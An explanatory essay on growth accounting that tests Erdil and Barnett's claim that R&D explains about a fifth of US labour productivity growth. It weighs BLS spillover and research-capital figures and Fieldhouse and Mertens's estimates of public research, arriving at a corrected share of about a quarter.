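# How much economic growth comes from research and development, and whether AI research will follow the same pattern

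## What does it mean to say that research explains a share of growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Research and development (R&D) is organised work to create or apply new knowledge, from university physics to a car maker's tests of a new brake pad. Since the 1950s economists have tried to work out how much of growth comes from R&D and how much from everything else that lets people produce more: additional machines, better-educated workers, better management, the copying of a competitor's methods. The answer matters for science budgets, and lately it has found a second use in arguments about artificial intelligence. In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimated, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that R&D had driven only about a fifth of the growth in US output per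 hour since 1988. They inferred that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary work. (Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI.)

A figure such as "a fifth" comes from growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among measured inputs and leaves a remainder. Saying that research "explains" a fifth of growth means only that this method assigns a fifth of growth to research. What we can conclude from the figure therefore depends on how the method divides growth.

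### How the split works

A joinery workshop may make more tables per hour than it did last year because the owner bought a power saw or replaced an apprentice with a trained joiner. Or she may have kept the same tools and staff but rearranged the floor so that nobody carries boards across the room twice. Growth accounting sorts the gains of a whole economy into roughly these three categories.

An economy's output is its value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the energy, materials and services they buy in, adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked (the saw). Labour composition is the mix of workers by education, age and sex, and it improves when hours shift towards groups that earn higher wages (the trained joiner). Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined capital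 and labour, and its growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting growth in the measured inputs (the floor plan).

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook chapter from the agency that compiles the official American figures (BLS for short), begins from a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs:

Q = A × f(K, L)

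Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is the level of productivity. Because A multiplies the whole function, a rise in A makes the same capital and labour yield more, and by the same proportion whatever the mix of the two. Turning levels into growth rates gives the growth accounting equation:

growth of Q = growth of A + s × growth of K + (1 − s) × growth of L

Here s is the share of the economy's income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − s is the share that goes to workers. Statisticians can measure every term except the growth of A, so they calculate it by subtraction.

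The equation uses income shares in place of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in an input, and nobody can observe it directly for a whole economy. If markets are competitive, however, a firm will rent machines until the last one brings in just what it costs, so the rental price equals the value of what one more machine adds to output. Multiplying that price by the number of machines and dividing by the value of output gives capital's share of income, which is therefore also the elasticity. If the owners of capital receive 36 cents of every dollar of income, 1% more capital should raise output by about 0.36%.

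The first assumption is that markets are competitive. Where firms can charge more than their marginal cost, the shares no longer match the elasticities and the remainder is biased. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the measure, sees no way to avoid this as long as prices have to stand in for marginal products, which can't be observed. The second assumption is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output, so the two shares add up to one. BLS lists this as a condition of the equation, but Hulten points out that the derivation itself does not require it. Statisticians need it in practice because most firms own their machines and pay no visible rent on them. Statisticians therefore calculate capital's income by subtracting labour's pay from the value of output, which is accurate only if the difference includes nothing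 else.

One more rearrangement gives the version that matters here. Growth in labour input is growth in hours plus growth in labour composition. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides leaves:

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + s × growth of capital per hour + (1 − s) × growth of labour composition

### The American figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), an annual release published on 19 March, gives the split for the US private nonfarm business sector. That sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and private households. The last three are left out because statisticians estimate their output largely from what their workers earn, so their measured productivity would hardly move whatever happened to their actual productivity.

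From 1987 to 2024 labour productivity grew 2.0% a year. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points of that, labour composition 0.3 and TFP 0.9. The parts add up to 2.1 because BLS rounds each one separately.

| Private nonfarm business, % a year | 1987–2024 | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| from capital deepening | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
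| from labour composition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| from TFP | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Readers can check the weights by dividing each input's contribution by its growth rate. Over 1987–2025, capital per hour grew 2.5% a year and contributed 0.9 points, which implies a capital share of about 0.36. Labour composition grew 0.5% a year and contributed 0.3 points, which implies a labour share of about 0.6. The two shares should sum to one, and rounding can explain why they sum to about 0.96.

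The steady 0.3 for labour composition hides swings in years when workers' own skills barely changed. The measure rose 2.8% in 2020 because businesses laid off their less skilled workers in the pandemic, then fell 0.8% the following year as the economy reopened. The method mechanically counts changes in who is employed as changes in the skill of the workforce.

Shares also depend on the period. TFP growth was nearly half of labour productivity growth in 2000–07 and two fifths of it in 2007–19. The share varies more in longer comparisons. In older BLS data that Hulten tabulates, TFP made up 64% of the growth in output per person in American private business from 1948 to 1973, and 17% from 1979 to 1990. Shares also depend on the denominator, which is easier to miss. Something that contributes 0.3 points a year accounts for a third of TFP growth, 15% of labour productivity growth and about a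 tenth of the growth in output (2.9% a year over 1987–2025). All three figures are correct, so a reader told that "research explains X percent of growth" needs to know which growth is meant. Rounding also makes shares less precise, since a published 0.3 may stand for anything between 0.25 and 0.35.

### What the remainder contains

Economists calculated the ratio of output to combined inputs before they had a theory of what it meant. Hulten, following the economist Zvi Griliches, traces the first mention of the ratio to 1937 and the first calculation to 1947. Robert Solow supplied the theory in a 1957 paper, which started from the production function and showed that, under the assumptions above, the remainder equals the growth of A. Economists have called the remainder the Solow residual ever since, and many have treated it as a measure of technical progress.

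The remainder includes more than technology, so that reading is too generous. A year before Solow's paper, Moses Abramovitz had called the remainder a "measure of our ignorance", and the label still fits. Economies of scale raise TFP without any new idea, as when a warehouse handles twice the parcels with less than twice the staff and shelving. Reallocation raises it too. When workers leave a badly run firm for a well-run one, average output per unit of input goes up, although neither firm has changed. The remainder also includes better management and efficiency gains such as those from a better floor plan.

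Errors in measuring prices also affect measured TFP growth. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, the improvement is counted as inflation and growth looks slower than it was. An official commission on the US consumer price index concluded in 1996 that missed quality improvements overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year. If an error of that size ran through all prices, true TFP growth since 1987 would be about 1.5% a year instead of 0.9%, before any matching correction to the price of machines. The commission studied only consumer prices and its estimate is thirty years old, so the 1.5% figure is only an illustration, but it shows that the error could be large relative to measured TFP growth.

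The remainder is also too narrow a measure of technology. In Solow's formula, A captures only improvements that cost nothing, which Hulten compares to manna from heaven. When a company pays for a laboratory and statisticians count the laboratory and its staff as inputs, the equation subtracts their contribution from growth to get the remainder. The remainder therefore leaves out much of the progress that somebody paid for, which matters a good deal for a question about research.

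### Where research sits in the accounts

National surveys count R&D by an international standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that, among other things, harmonises their statistics. The OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", which includes devising new applications of existing knowledge. Under its handbook for survey-takers, the *Frascati Manual* (2015), work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A shop manager who happens to find a quicker way to restock the shelves has innovated, but surveys don't count this as R&D.

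The same manual divides R&D into basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, applied research, which has a practical aim, and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes. Experimental development is by far the largest category in the United States, accounting for $625 billion of the $937 billion of R&D performed there in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Applied research accounted for $174 billion and basic research for $138 billion. Total US R&D was 3.4% of GDP in 2024, according to National Science Board figures cited by the AAU, an association of research universities, and private business funds three quarters of it.

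Research can benefit people who didn't pay for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company that develops and sells a new treatment. A competitor studies the approved product and uses what it learns to bring out a better one. The first company's earnings from its research are its private return. The competitor's gain is a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to someone other than whoever paid for it. The social return is the yearly gain to the whole economy per dollar of research, including spillovers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and earns an extra $10 million a year from it, while other firms gain $20 million a year. The private return is then 10% and the social return is 30%.

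BLS counts the two kinds of gain separately. It treats accumulated R&D as a capital asset, like buildings and software, so the owner's return appears under capital deepening. Spillovers appear in TFP because the firms that benefit from them produce more without using more inputs. BLS publishes a small R&D contribution to each. The full effect of research includes part of both, so looking only at TFP misses the owners' return.

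### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Research explains little growth" can mean that growth accounting attributes only a small share of past growth to R&D spending, as surveys count it. This could be true even if new technology caused nearly all growth, as long as most of that technology came from abroad or from people whom surveys don't count as researchers.

Erdil and Barnett call new technologies "certainly essential for long-run growth" and dispute only how much of that growth comes from explicit R&D. They do not make the much stronger claim that technology explains little growth. Growth accounts cannot settle that claim, because TFP includes a good deal besides technology, and some technology arrives inside new machines and is counted as capital. The accounts record the channel through which growth came, which may not be its cause.

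Policy usually depends on a different claim, that more research would raise growth only a little. Research's share of past growth is poor evidence about this, because the claim concerns the effect of the next dollar spent. BLS calculates research's contribution to growth in a given year by multiplying its rate of return by the increase in the R&D stock, then dividing by output. Suppose that the stock rises by an amount equal to 0.5% of output and that each added dollar yields 40 cents a year. Research then contributes 0.2 percentage points of growth, a tenth of the American total. That share is small because little was added to the stock, even though the 40% return is high. An input can also have a large share because there is a lot of it, even if adding more would yield little.

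Erdil and Barnett also reject the strong form of this last claim. They accept that a technology that could fully automate R&D, but was used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. By comparison, American labour productivity has grown by 2.0% a year from all sources.

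## What do Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett claim?

Erdil and Barnett wrote their Epoch AI essay against a view they found common among the people who run AI companies, that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed five ways AI could benefit humanity in "Machines of Loving Grace", and Erdil and Barnett class three of them as research (in biology, neuroscience and economics). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked of AI curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI comes closest to their position, since he compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he still expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

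Erdil and Barnett accept that automating R&D alone would speed up growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use for an AI that could do a researcher's whole job. Such an AI could also do most other jobs, and the people in those jobs together earn far more than researchers do.

### The calculation

The essay takes its starting figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 0.8% a year over the same period, and R&D financed by private firms accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that growth.

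The authors then add public research. Government pays for only about a quarter of American R&D, but publicly funded work may have larger spillovers. The essay relies on a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, which credits public R&D with about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. The rest is arithmetic:

0.2 (private) + 0.2 (public) = 0.4 points a year

0.4 ÷ 0.8 = half of TFP growth

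0.4 ÷ 1.9 = about 21% of labour productivity growth

The essay's headline figure of 20% comes from the last line. Because the inputs are so small, rounding alone could change this figure noticeably. If each 0.2 could be anything between 0.15 and 0.25, the share ranges from about 16% to 26%. This range doesn't account for any doubt about whether the official statistics support the inputs.

By Erdil and Barnett's figures, capital deepening accounts for around half of labour productivity growth. They attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing (productivity gains from accumulated production experience) and the spread of existing knowledge to new users. They add that the fifth that comes from research depends partly on laboratories and equipment, so AI researchers without these would not deliver all of it.

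### What the money suggests

Erdil and Barnett check the result against the country's spending. If capital deepening supplies 50% of productivity growth and private R&D supplies 10%, capital contributes five times as much. If investors can put their next dollar into either, and returns diminish equally fast in both, spending should follow the same ratio. They find that it does, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private R&D.

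The match is looser than that, because business funds only about three quarters of the $937 billion in official R&D statistics, so private R&D is nearer $0.7 trillion and the ratio nearer seven to one. A more basic problem is that firms invest according to what they themselves will earn. If most of the benefit of research goes to others, firms will spend too little on it, and their low spending is a poor measure of its value. Erdil and Barnett raise this objection themselves, and also note that additional researchers may partly duplicate each other's work. They reply that TFP varies between places and periods for so many other reasons that research is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

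Erdil and Barnett next compare elasticities. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, which they think is probably about five times the elasticity with respect to R&D. That would put the R&D elasticity at roughly 0.12. If those values held for large changes, doubling the workforce with AI workers would raise output by about 52% (2 to the power 0.6 is 1.52), while doubling research would eventually raise it by about 9%. They also calculate a higher R&D elasticity, around 0.3, using the assumption in a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues that research drives all TFP growth. They call this assumption unsupported. Under it, doubling research would raise output by about 23%, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

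They add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate the work that the most money is spent on.

Together, those two ratios imply that extra research labour would raise output about four times as much per dollar as extra ordinary labour, though this conclusion isn't in the essay. Adding 1% to ordinary labour costs 20 times as much as adding 1% to research labour, but raises output only five times as much. The gain from research would take years to arrive and would shrink if the extra researchers needed extra laboratories, but someone with a limited supply of AI workers might still do best to start them on research. The essay's argument is strongest when there are enough AI workers to fill both kinds of job, because there is much more ordinary work than research.

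Erdil and Barnett also use "value" to mean both what AI companies earn and what society gains. They say that companies doing research capture little of its benefit as profit, which gives AI developers a reason to sell systems that do ordinary work. That is a good argument about where AI companies will earn their revenue, but it doesn't support the claim about value to society, because the benefits that a company fails to capture still reach other people.

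### The "general automation explosion"

Erdil and Barnett expect economic growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or higher, in a process they call a "general automation explosion".

Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because firms could build more AI workers just as they build more machines. The economy would produce more, reinvest part of the extra output in chips, power plants and factories, and so get still more AI workers.

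With constant returns to scale, growth would be fast but steady. Erdil and Barnett expect increasing returns, because a larger economy also raises its TFP through learning by doing and other channels besides formal R&D. If each doubling of inputs also makes them 10% more productive, output rises 2.2 times, and an economy that keeps reinvesting the same fraction of its output reaches each doubling of inputs sooner than the last. Erdil and Barnett claim that research supplies the smaller part of the rise in TFP at every stage, even after AI has taken over research entirely.

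Erdil and Barnett think the rival account is unlikely. In that account, AI systems in a few laboratories take over the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work even faster, and the resulting very capable AI then transforms the rest of the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion" narrative. Erdil and Barnett doubt it because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, and because they expect AI to master a broad range of routine jobs before it can do everything a scientist does.

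In the laboratory-first version, a company could be close to a decisive advance while most people's jobs had barely changed. In Erdil and Barnett's version, several waves of automation disrupt labour markets before growth explodes or medicine greatly extends lives. They conclude that forecasters should not assume public opinion about AI will stay the same until the most dramatic effects arrive, because many people will have lost jobs to it by then. They also advise individuals to plan for AI to automate jobs over years or even decades, rather than all at once.

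### Technology without research

When Barnett linked to the Epoch AI essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether he really thought that curing all disease and solving ageing would be worth less than automating jobs. Barnett replied that the essay ranks explicit R&D, not technological progress as a whole, below broad automation. Progress, he said, also needs infrastructure, tools and people to build, install and run what researchers invent. He then restated the thesis as a claim that could in principle be tested, which is that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than broadly automating labour outside R&D.

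Barnett's version is easier to defend than the essay's title. Someone who believes in the power of technology can accept it, as long as much of that technology comes from outside research departments. His version also makes the argument depend heavily on how one distinguishes research from ordinary work.

That boundary came up a few weeks later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Patel asked about process engineers at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, who look for ways to get more working chips out of each production run. He said that if AIs replaced them, he would call the result R&D. Erdil began to answer in terms of learning by doing, then argued more broadly that an economy has to scale everything at once, and that neither research nor labour and capital would be enough without the other. He did not say whether the engineers'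 work counts as R&D. If it does, research accounts for more of growth, and the case for "ordinary" automation is correspondingly weaker.

Erdil's light bulb example, from the same conversation, has this problem too. He pointed out that the basic idea (make something hot and it glows) was easy, but that Edison then spent a great deal of time trying out filaments. Even a good bulb was no use in 1880 to homes without electricity, he added, so someone had to build power stations and lines. The power stations fit his argument well, but the filament trials don't, because testing materials to make a better product is experimental development.

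### From the essay to the company

By then Erdil and Barnett had a commercial stake in the argument. On 17 April 2025 they and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company to build tools for automating work. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) bet that "the lion's share of value" from AI would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase adapted from Amodei. They put the market at the total amount workers earn, which is $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize sells simulated work assignments, such as fixing a faulty program, to AI laboratories, along with a system for grading them. The laboratories train their models by having them attempt the assignments and rewarding good grades.

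Fortune reported that some critics took the launch of Mechanize as a sign that Epoch AI's research had been contributing to the development of more capable AI all along. The founders now profit if people believe that the money is in automating ordinary work. That is a reason to check their numbers but not to reject them, and the essay came out before the company launched. Patel has invested in Mechanize, which he disclosed, but he argued the other side for much of the interview.

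In the interview, Erdil and Besiroglu softened the essay's position in places. Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because engines mattered but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil said that people misread them as dismissing research, when they hold only that it matters less than some other inputs, none of which is sufficient alone. Patel suggested that robots might build factories for more robots somewhere in a desert while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Erdil agreed that a self-reinforcing process could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, but thought this would be inefficient because chipmaking draws on suppliers everywhere and AI learns from data that the whole economy generates.

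Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything that people can do remotely by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat sooner. Erdil and Barnett also disagree about timing, and they devoted a podcast episode to the subject, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, in the month the essay appeared.

The three founders extended the argument to medicine in August 2025. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) attributes slow medical progress to a world economy too small to support radically new treatments. The founders argue that no amount of medical research could have put MRI scanners into hospitals in 1925, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, and the industries that supply these did not yet exist. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it remained largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment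 in the 1940s made it possible to grow the mould on a large scale.

These are good examples of medical research not being enough on its own, but they are weaker evidence against research in general. Computers and radio electronics came partly from other people's R&D, and engineers who work out how to ferment penicillin in bulk may well be doing experimental development. The examples do support Barnett's point in the comments that an invention needs a lot of other work before anyone benefits.

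In May 2026 Mechanize still described automating all valuable work as its long-term goal, with software engineering as its current focus. In the medical essay, the founders had said they chose software because the industry is large and reaches into the rest of the economy. The choice is a little odd given their thesis, because AI laboratories employ many software engineers, and a tool that replaces them would also speed up AI research.

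When they started the company, the founders did not think this replacement was close. *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) said that AI already outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks but was far from able to do the whole job. Erdil, now the company's chief technology officer, was still making a similar point in 2026. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil discuss a test that gives AI models 24 hours to write a program imitating the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. The models' programs typically started games well but performed badly once play began, because no model had tested its work by playing. Erdil thinks such software becomes good through bug reports from many users, and that nobody can work out all the faults in advance. He similarly thinks that much of what people know in the economy comes from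 making and using things.

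## How much US productivity growth do the statistics credit to research?

Erdil and Barnett credit private research with 0.2 percentage points of growth a year and public research with another 0.2. The private figure leaves out part of what private research contributes, and the public figure comes from a 2023 draft whose authors later lowered their estimate. Correcting both raises research's share of US labour productivity growth from about a fifth to about a quarter. The corrected figure still relies on BLS's assumption that every extra dollar in the stock of private research is worth 30 cents a year to firms other than the one that paid for it.

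### Spillovers from private research

The private figure comes from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics series, *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. It covers only spillovers from research that private firms pay for. BLS leaves out research that the federal government pays companies to do, such as an aircraft maker's work on a new wing for the Pentagon, because earlier studies found that such research had little visible effect on productivity.

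BLS starts by building up a stock of research. It adds together past spending, adjusted for inflation, allows for a delay before new research affects production, and subtracts depreciation as old knowledge loses its value. The contribution to growth in a given year is then:

contribution = (rate of return × increase in the research stock) ÷ previous year's output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)* shows the R&D stock rising from $2,677 billion in 2018 to $2,748 billion in 2019, in 2012 prices, an increase of $71 billion. At a return of 30%, that increase is worth about $21 billion a year to other firms. This is about 0.15% of output in a sector that produces about $14 trillion, which matches the 0.15 percentage points that BLS gives as R&D's contribution to productivity growth in 2019.

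The spending and output in this calculation are data, but the 30% return is an assumption. BLS took it from a large group of studies of firms, industries and individual research projects, and applies it to every year. The estimated contribution is proportional to the assumed return, so a return of 60% would double the long-run contribution from 0.2 points to 0.4, and a return of 15% would halve it to 0.1. BLS doesn't check the result against measured TFP. With the same research spending and output, it would report 0.2 points even if TFP had not grown at all.

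The 30% looks reasonable next to other estimates. *R&D and Productivity Growth*, Sveikauskas's literature review for the BLS, puts the private return at perhaps 25%. In 2013, Bloom and colleagues estimated the total return on private research, including spillovers, at 55%. The difference is 30 percentage points, although published estimates vary so widely that the exact match is partly luck.

The series also uses the same return for every year, so it can't show whether a dollar of research became more or less useful to other firms over time. The contribution was 0.34 points in 2002 and only 0.07 in 2012, because the stock grew by about $110 billion in the first year and $29 billion in the second.

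The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could have assumed a constant elasticity instead, so that each 1% increase in the research stock always raised productivity by the same percentage. BLS rejected this in its 2012 technical note because the research stock grows faster than output, so a constant elasticity would imply a steep fall in the return on each dollar. From 1987 to 2019 the stock grew about 3.6-fold and output about 2.5-fold. An elasticity that matched a 30% return in 1987 would therefore imply a return of about 21% in 2019, and a contribution that year of 0.10 points instead of 0.15. BLS called the implied fall artificial, which may be right, but spending figures can't show whether the return really fell.

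### The return to the firm that paid

Erdil and Barnett leave out what a firm earns from its own research when they treat the 0.2 points as the whole contribution of private research. BLS excludes that return from TFP because it already counts a laboratory's staff and equipment as inputs, and it assumes their value roughly equals the value of the technology they produce for their employer.

The statistics now list a firm's return on its own research separately. US national accounts used to treat research spending as an immediate expense, like a firm's electricity bill. In the 2000s the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, planned to start treating it as investment around 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that growth in research capital per hour worked contributed 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1987 to 2024. It tells readers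 to combine this return with the spillovers to see the overall effect of research. Together they come to 0.3 points a year, 50% more than Erdil and Barnett counted.

| Private nonfarm business, points a year | 1987–2024 | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Research capital (the owner's return) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
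| Spillovers from private research | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both, as a share of labour productivity growth | 15% | 18% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The two lines use different measures of the research stock. For 2007, BEA valued privately financed research at $1,183 billion as an asset to its owners, while BLS put the stock that produces spillovers at $1,775 billion. BLS assumes that knowledge takes longer to reach other firms but stays useful to them for longer than to its owner. For example, a drug company may lose most of its income from a drug when the patent expires, while its competitors keep using what they learned from it.

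In 2024 both contributions were 0.3 percentage points, so private research accounted for 0.6 points of growth, twice its long-run average. Its share of labour productivity growth rose only from 15% to 20%, because labour productivity also grew unusually fast that year.

Figures for single years can be misleading. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for research capital, the contribution was 0.6 points in 2020 and zero in 2021. Businesses cut hours worked sharply at the start of the pandemic, which raised research capital per hour without a surge in research, and hours then rose by 5.5% in 2021. The 2024 figure is more informative because hours hardly changed. Research capital grew 6.3% that year, compared with an average of 4.7% a year since 1987.

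Counting the owner's return also weakens Erdil and Barnett's check against national spending. They estimated that capital contributed five times as much to growth as private research, which matched a spending ratio of about five to one. When research capital is counted as research instead, other capital contributes about 0.8 points and private research 0.3, a ratio of less than three to one. Research then appears to contribute more per dollar than other investment, as one would expect if firms underinvest in it because others share the benefits.

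### What public research adds

Government-funded research is harder to assess because Congress may raise science budgets when the economy is doing well or when a promising technology has already appeared. Productivity might then have grown without the extra funding. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to isolate funding changes that were unrelated to either condition.

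They collected Congress's research appropriations for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, which together account for around 90% of federal R&D spending. Appropriations are a better starting point than spending because agencies often spend the money years later, by which time researchers and companies may have adjusted their plans.

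Fieldhouse and Mertens then looked at every year from 1947 to 2019 in which an agency's appropriation rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation. They found 257 such changes and used budget documents, presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to work out the reason for each. They excluded 46 changes that Congress made in response to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra money it gave NIH in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes with other motives, such as the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite.

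Finally, they followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 and controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market. After nondefence appropriations rose, TFP stayed flat for several years and then climbed slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1% eventually raised business TFP by about 0.2%. Valuable patents and the number of researchers increased before TFP did, which makes it more plausible that the research caused the gain.

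Some of the 0.2% came from infrastructure, because state and local governments built more schools, roads and water systems after federal research funding rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted this effect, using other economists' estimates of how much infrastructure raises productivity. That left an elasticity of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.15), meaning that TFP rises by 0.11% when growth in nondefence research capital raises total government research capital by 1%. Since nondefence research makes up about half of the total, a 1% rise in nondefence research capital alone raises TFP by about 0.06%. If nondefence research capital grows by 3% a year, it adds 0.18 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

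Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable effect of defence research on productivity. The estimated elasticity was −0.13, with an interval from −1.20 to 0.04, so the effect could be positive or negative. Secrecy may keep military results from reaching other firms, or the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens set the contribution of defence research to zero when they calculate shares of growth. This probably understates its contribution, since the military helped develop the computer and the internet.

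The nondefence result depends a good deal on the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens exclude all changes in NASA's budget, the estimate stays at 0.11, but the upper end of the interval rises to 0.20. If they also estimate separate effects for defence and nondefence research, the interval becomes too wide to be of much use. The elasticity also depends on depreciation. It is 0.18 if research capital never loses value and 0.09 if it loses value twice as fast as BEA assumes.

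In their 2023 drafts, Fieldhouse and Mertens credited government research with about a quarter of TFP growth since the Second World War, the share that Erdil and Barnett used. Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered it to a fifth in November 2024, four months before the Epoch AI essay appeared, and kept it there in their December 2025 version. The revision makes little difference to the total, since a quarter of 0.9 points is about 0.23 and a fifth is 0.18.

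### Why BLS gives public research less credit

In its 2012 note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumed a 10% return on public research, a third of its rate for private research. It had very little evidence. The most relevant study, by the economists Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, covered 16 rich countries from 1980 to 1998 and found that public research raised productivity at least as much as business research did. BLS was reluctant to rely on a single study, and pointed out that much government and university research has no commercial aim or produces benefits that growth statistics miss. It said it might have chosen a return of 5 to 10% without the study, but thought 10 to 15% more likely given the study's results.

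With that return, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* credits public research with 0.05 points of growth a year from 1987 to 2016. Fieldhouse and Mertens credit it with 0.19 points a year in both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021, nearly four times as much. Their estimated rate of return, 140 to 210%, is even further from the BLS rate, but the two rates are not directly comparable. BLS assumes that knowledge loses its value more slowly, so it applies its rate to a much larger stock of research.

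The Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate is the better one to use, despite its dependence on the space race, because they measured what happened to productivity after funding changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chose its rate of return by judgement, and its estimate depends directly on that rate. In the 2012 edition of its table, BLS noted that a 15% return would have raised the public contribution for 1987–2010 from 0.04 percentage points to 0.06.

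Public research also helps explain why American productivity growth slowed around 1970. *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth* (Sveikauskas, 1986), one of the studies behind the BLS method, credited R&D with only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year after the war and concluded that it had no substantial effect on the slowdown after 1973. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's main calculation, however, the contribution of government research fell from 0.48 points a year in 1947–69 to 0.25 in 1970–89. Total TFP growth fell by 1.0 point between those periods, so weaker growth in public research would account for nearly a quarter of the slowdown.

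### The corrected share

The three contributions can now be added together:

0.2 (private spillovers) + 0.1 (research capital) + 0.18 (public research) = 0.48 points a year

0.48 ÷ 2.0 = 24% of labour productivity growth

The statistics count the owners' return on research as capital deepening, so research's share of TFP growth alone is about 42% (0.38 ÷ 0.9). Erdil and Barnett put that share at half, so their essay slightly overstates research's share of TFP growth and understates its share of labour productivity growth.

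| Assumptions | Private spillovers | Research capital | Public research | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | 0.2 | left out | 0.2 | 21% |
| Corrected | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 24% |
| Corrected, with the BLS return on public research | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 18% |
| Corrected, with a 60% spillover return on private research | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 34% |

To credit research with half of labour productivity growth, BLS would have to assume a spillover return on private research of about 108%, more than three times the figure it uses now. Erdil and Barnett are therefore probably right that measured R&D accounts for less than half of growth, but "a fifth" is too precise.

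Research's share of productivity growth could be as low as 19% or as high as 30% if the rounding errors in the BLS figures all went in the same direction. Public research's contribution ranges from about 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points across the confidence interval for its elasticity.

The sum also combines figures that differ slightly in coverage and method. The BLS numbers cover private nonfarm business from 1987 to 2024. Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole business sector since the late 1940s, count government software as research capital, and adjust TFP for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. They estimate that public research contributed 0.19 points in recent decades, close to the 0.18 in the sum, but they get this by applying an average for the whole postwar period to those decades, so 0.18 is too high if public research has become less productive since the space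 race.

Double counting would also make the total too high. Suppose a university laboratory with a government grant discovers how a disease works, and a company develops a drug from the discovery. An estimate of the return on the company's research may include the drug's whole benefit, and an estimate for public research may count part of that benefit again. Both the 2012 note and the review by Sveikauskas warn of this problem. Nobody has measured the overlap for this sum, so the corrected share may be somewhat too high even if each of its parts is right.

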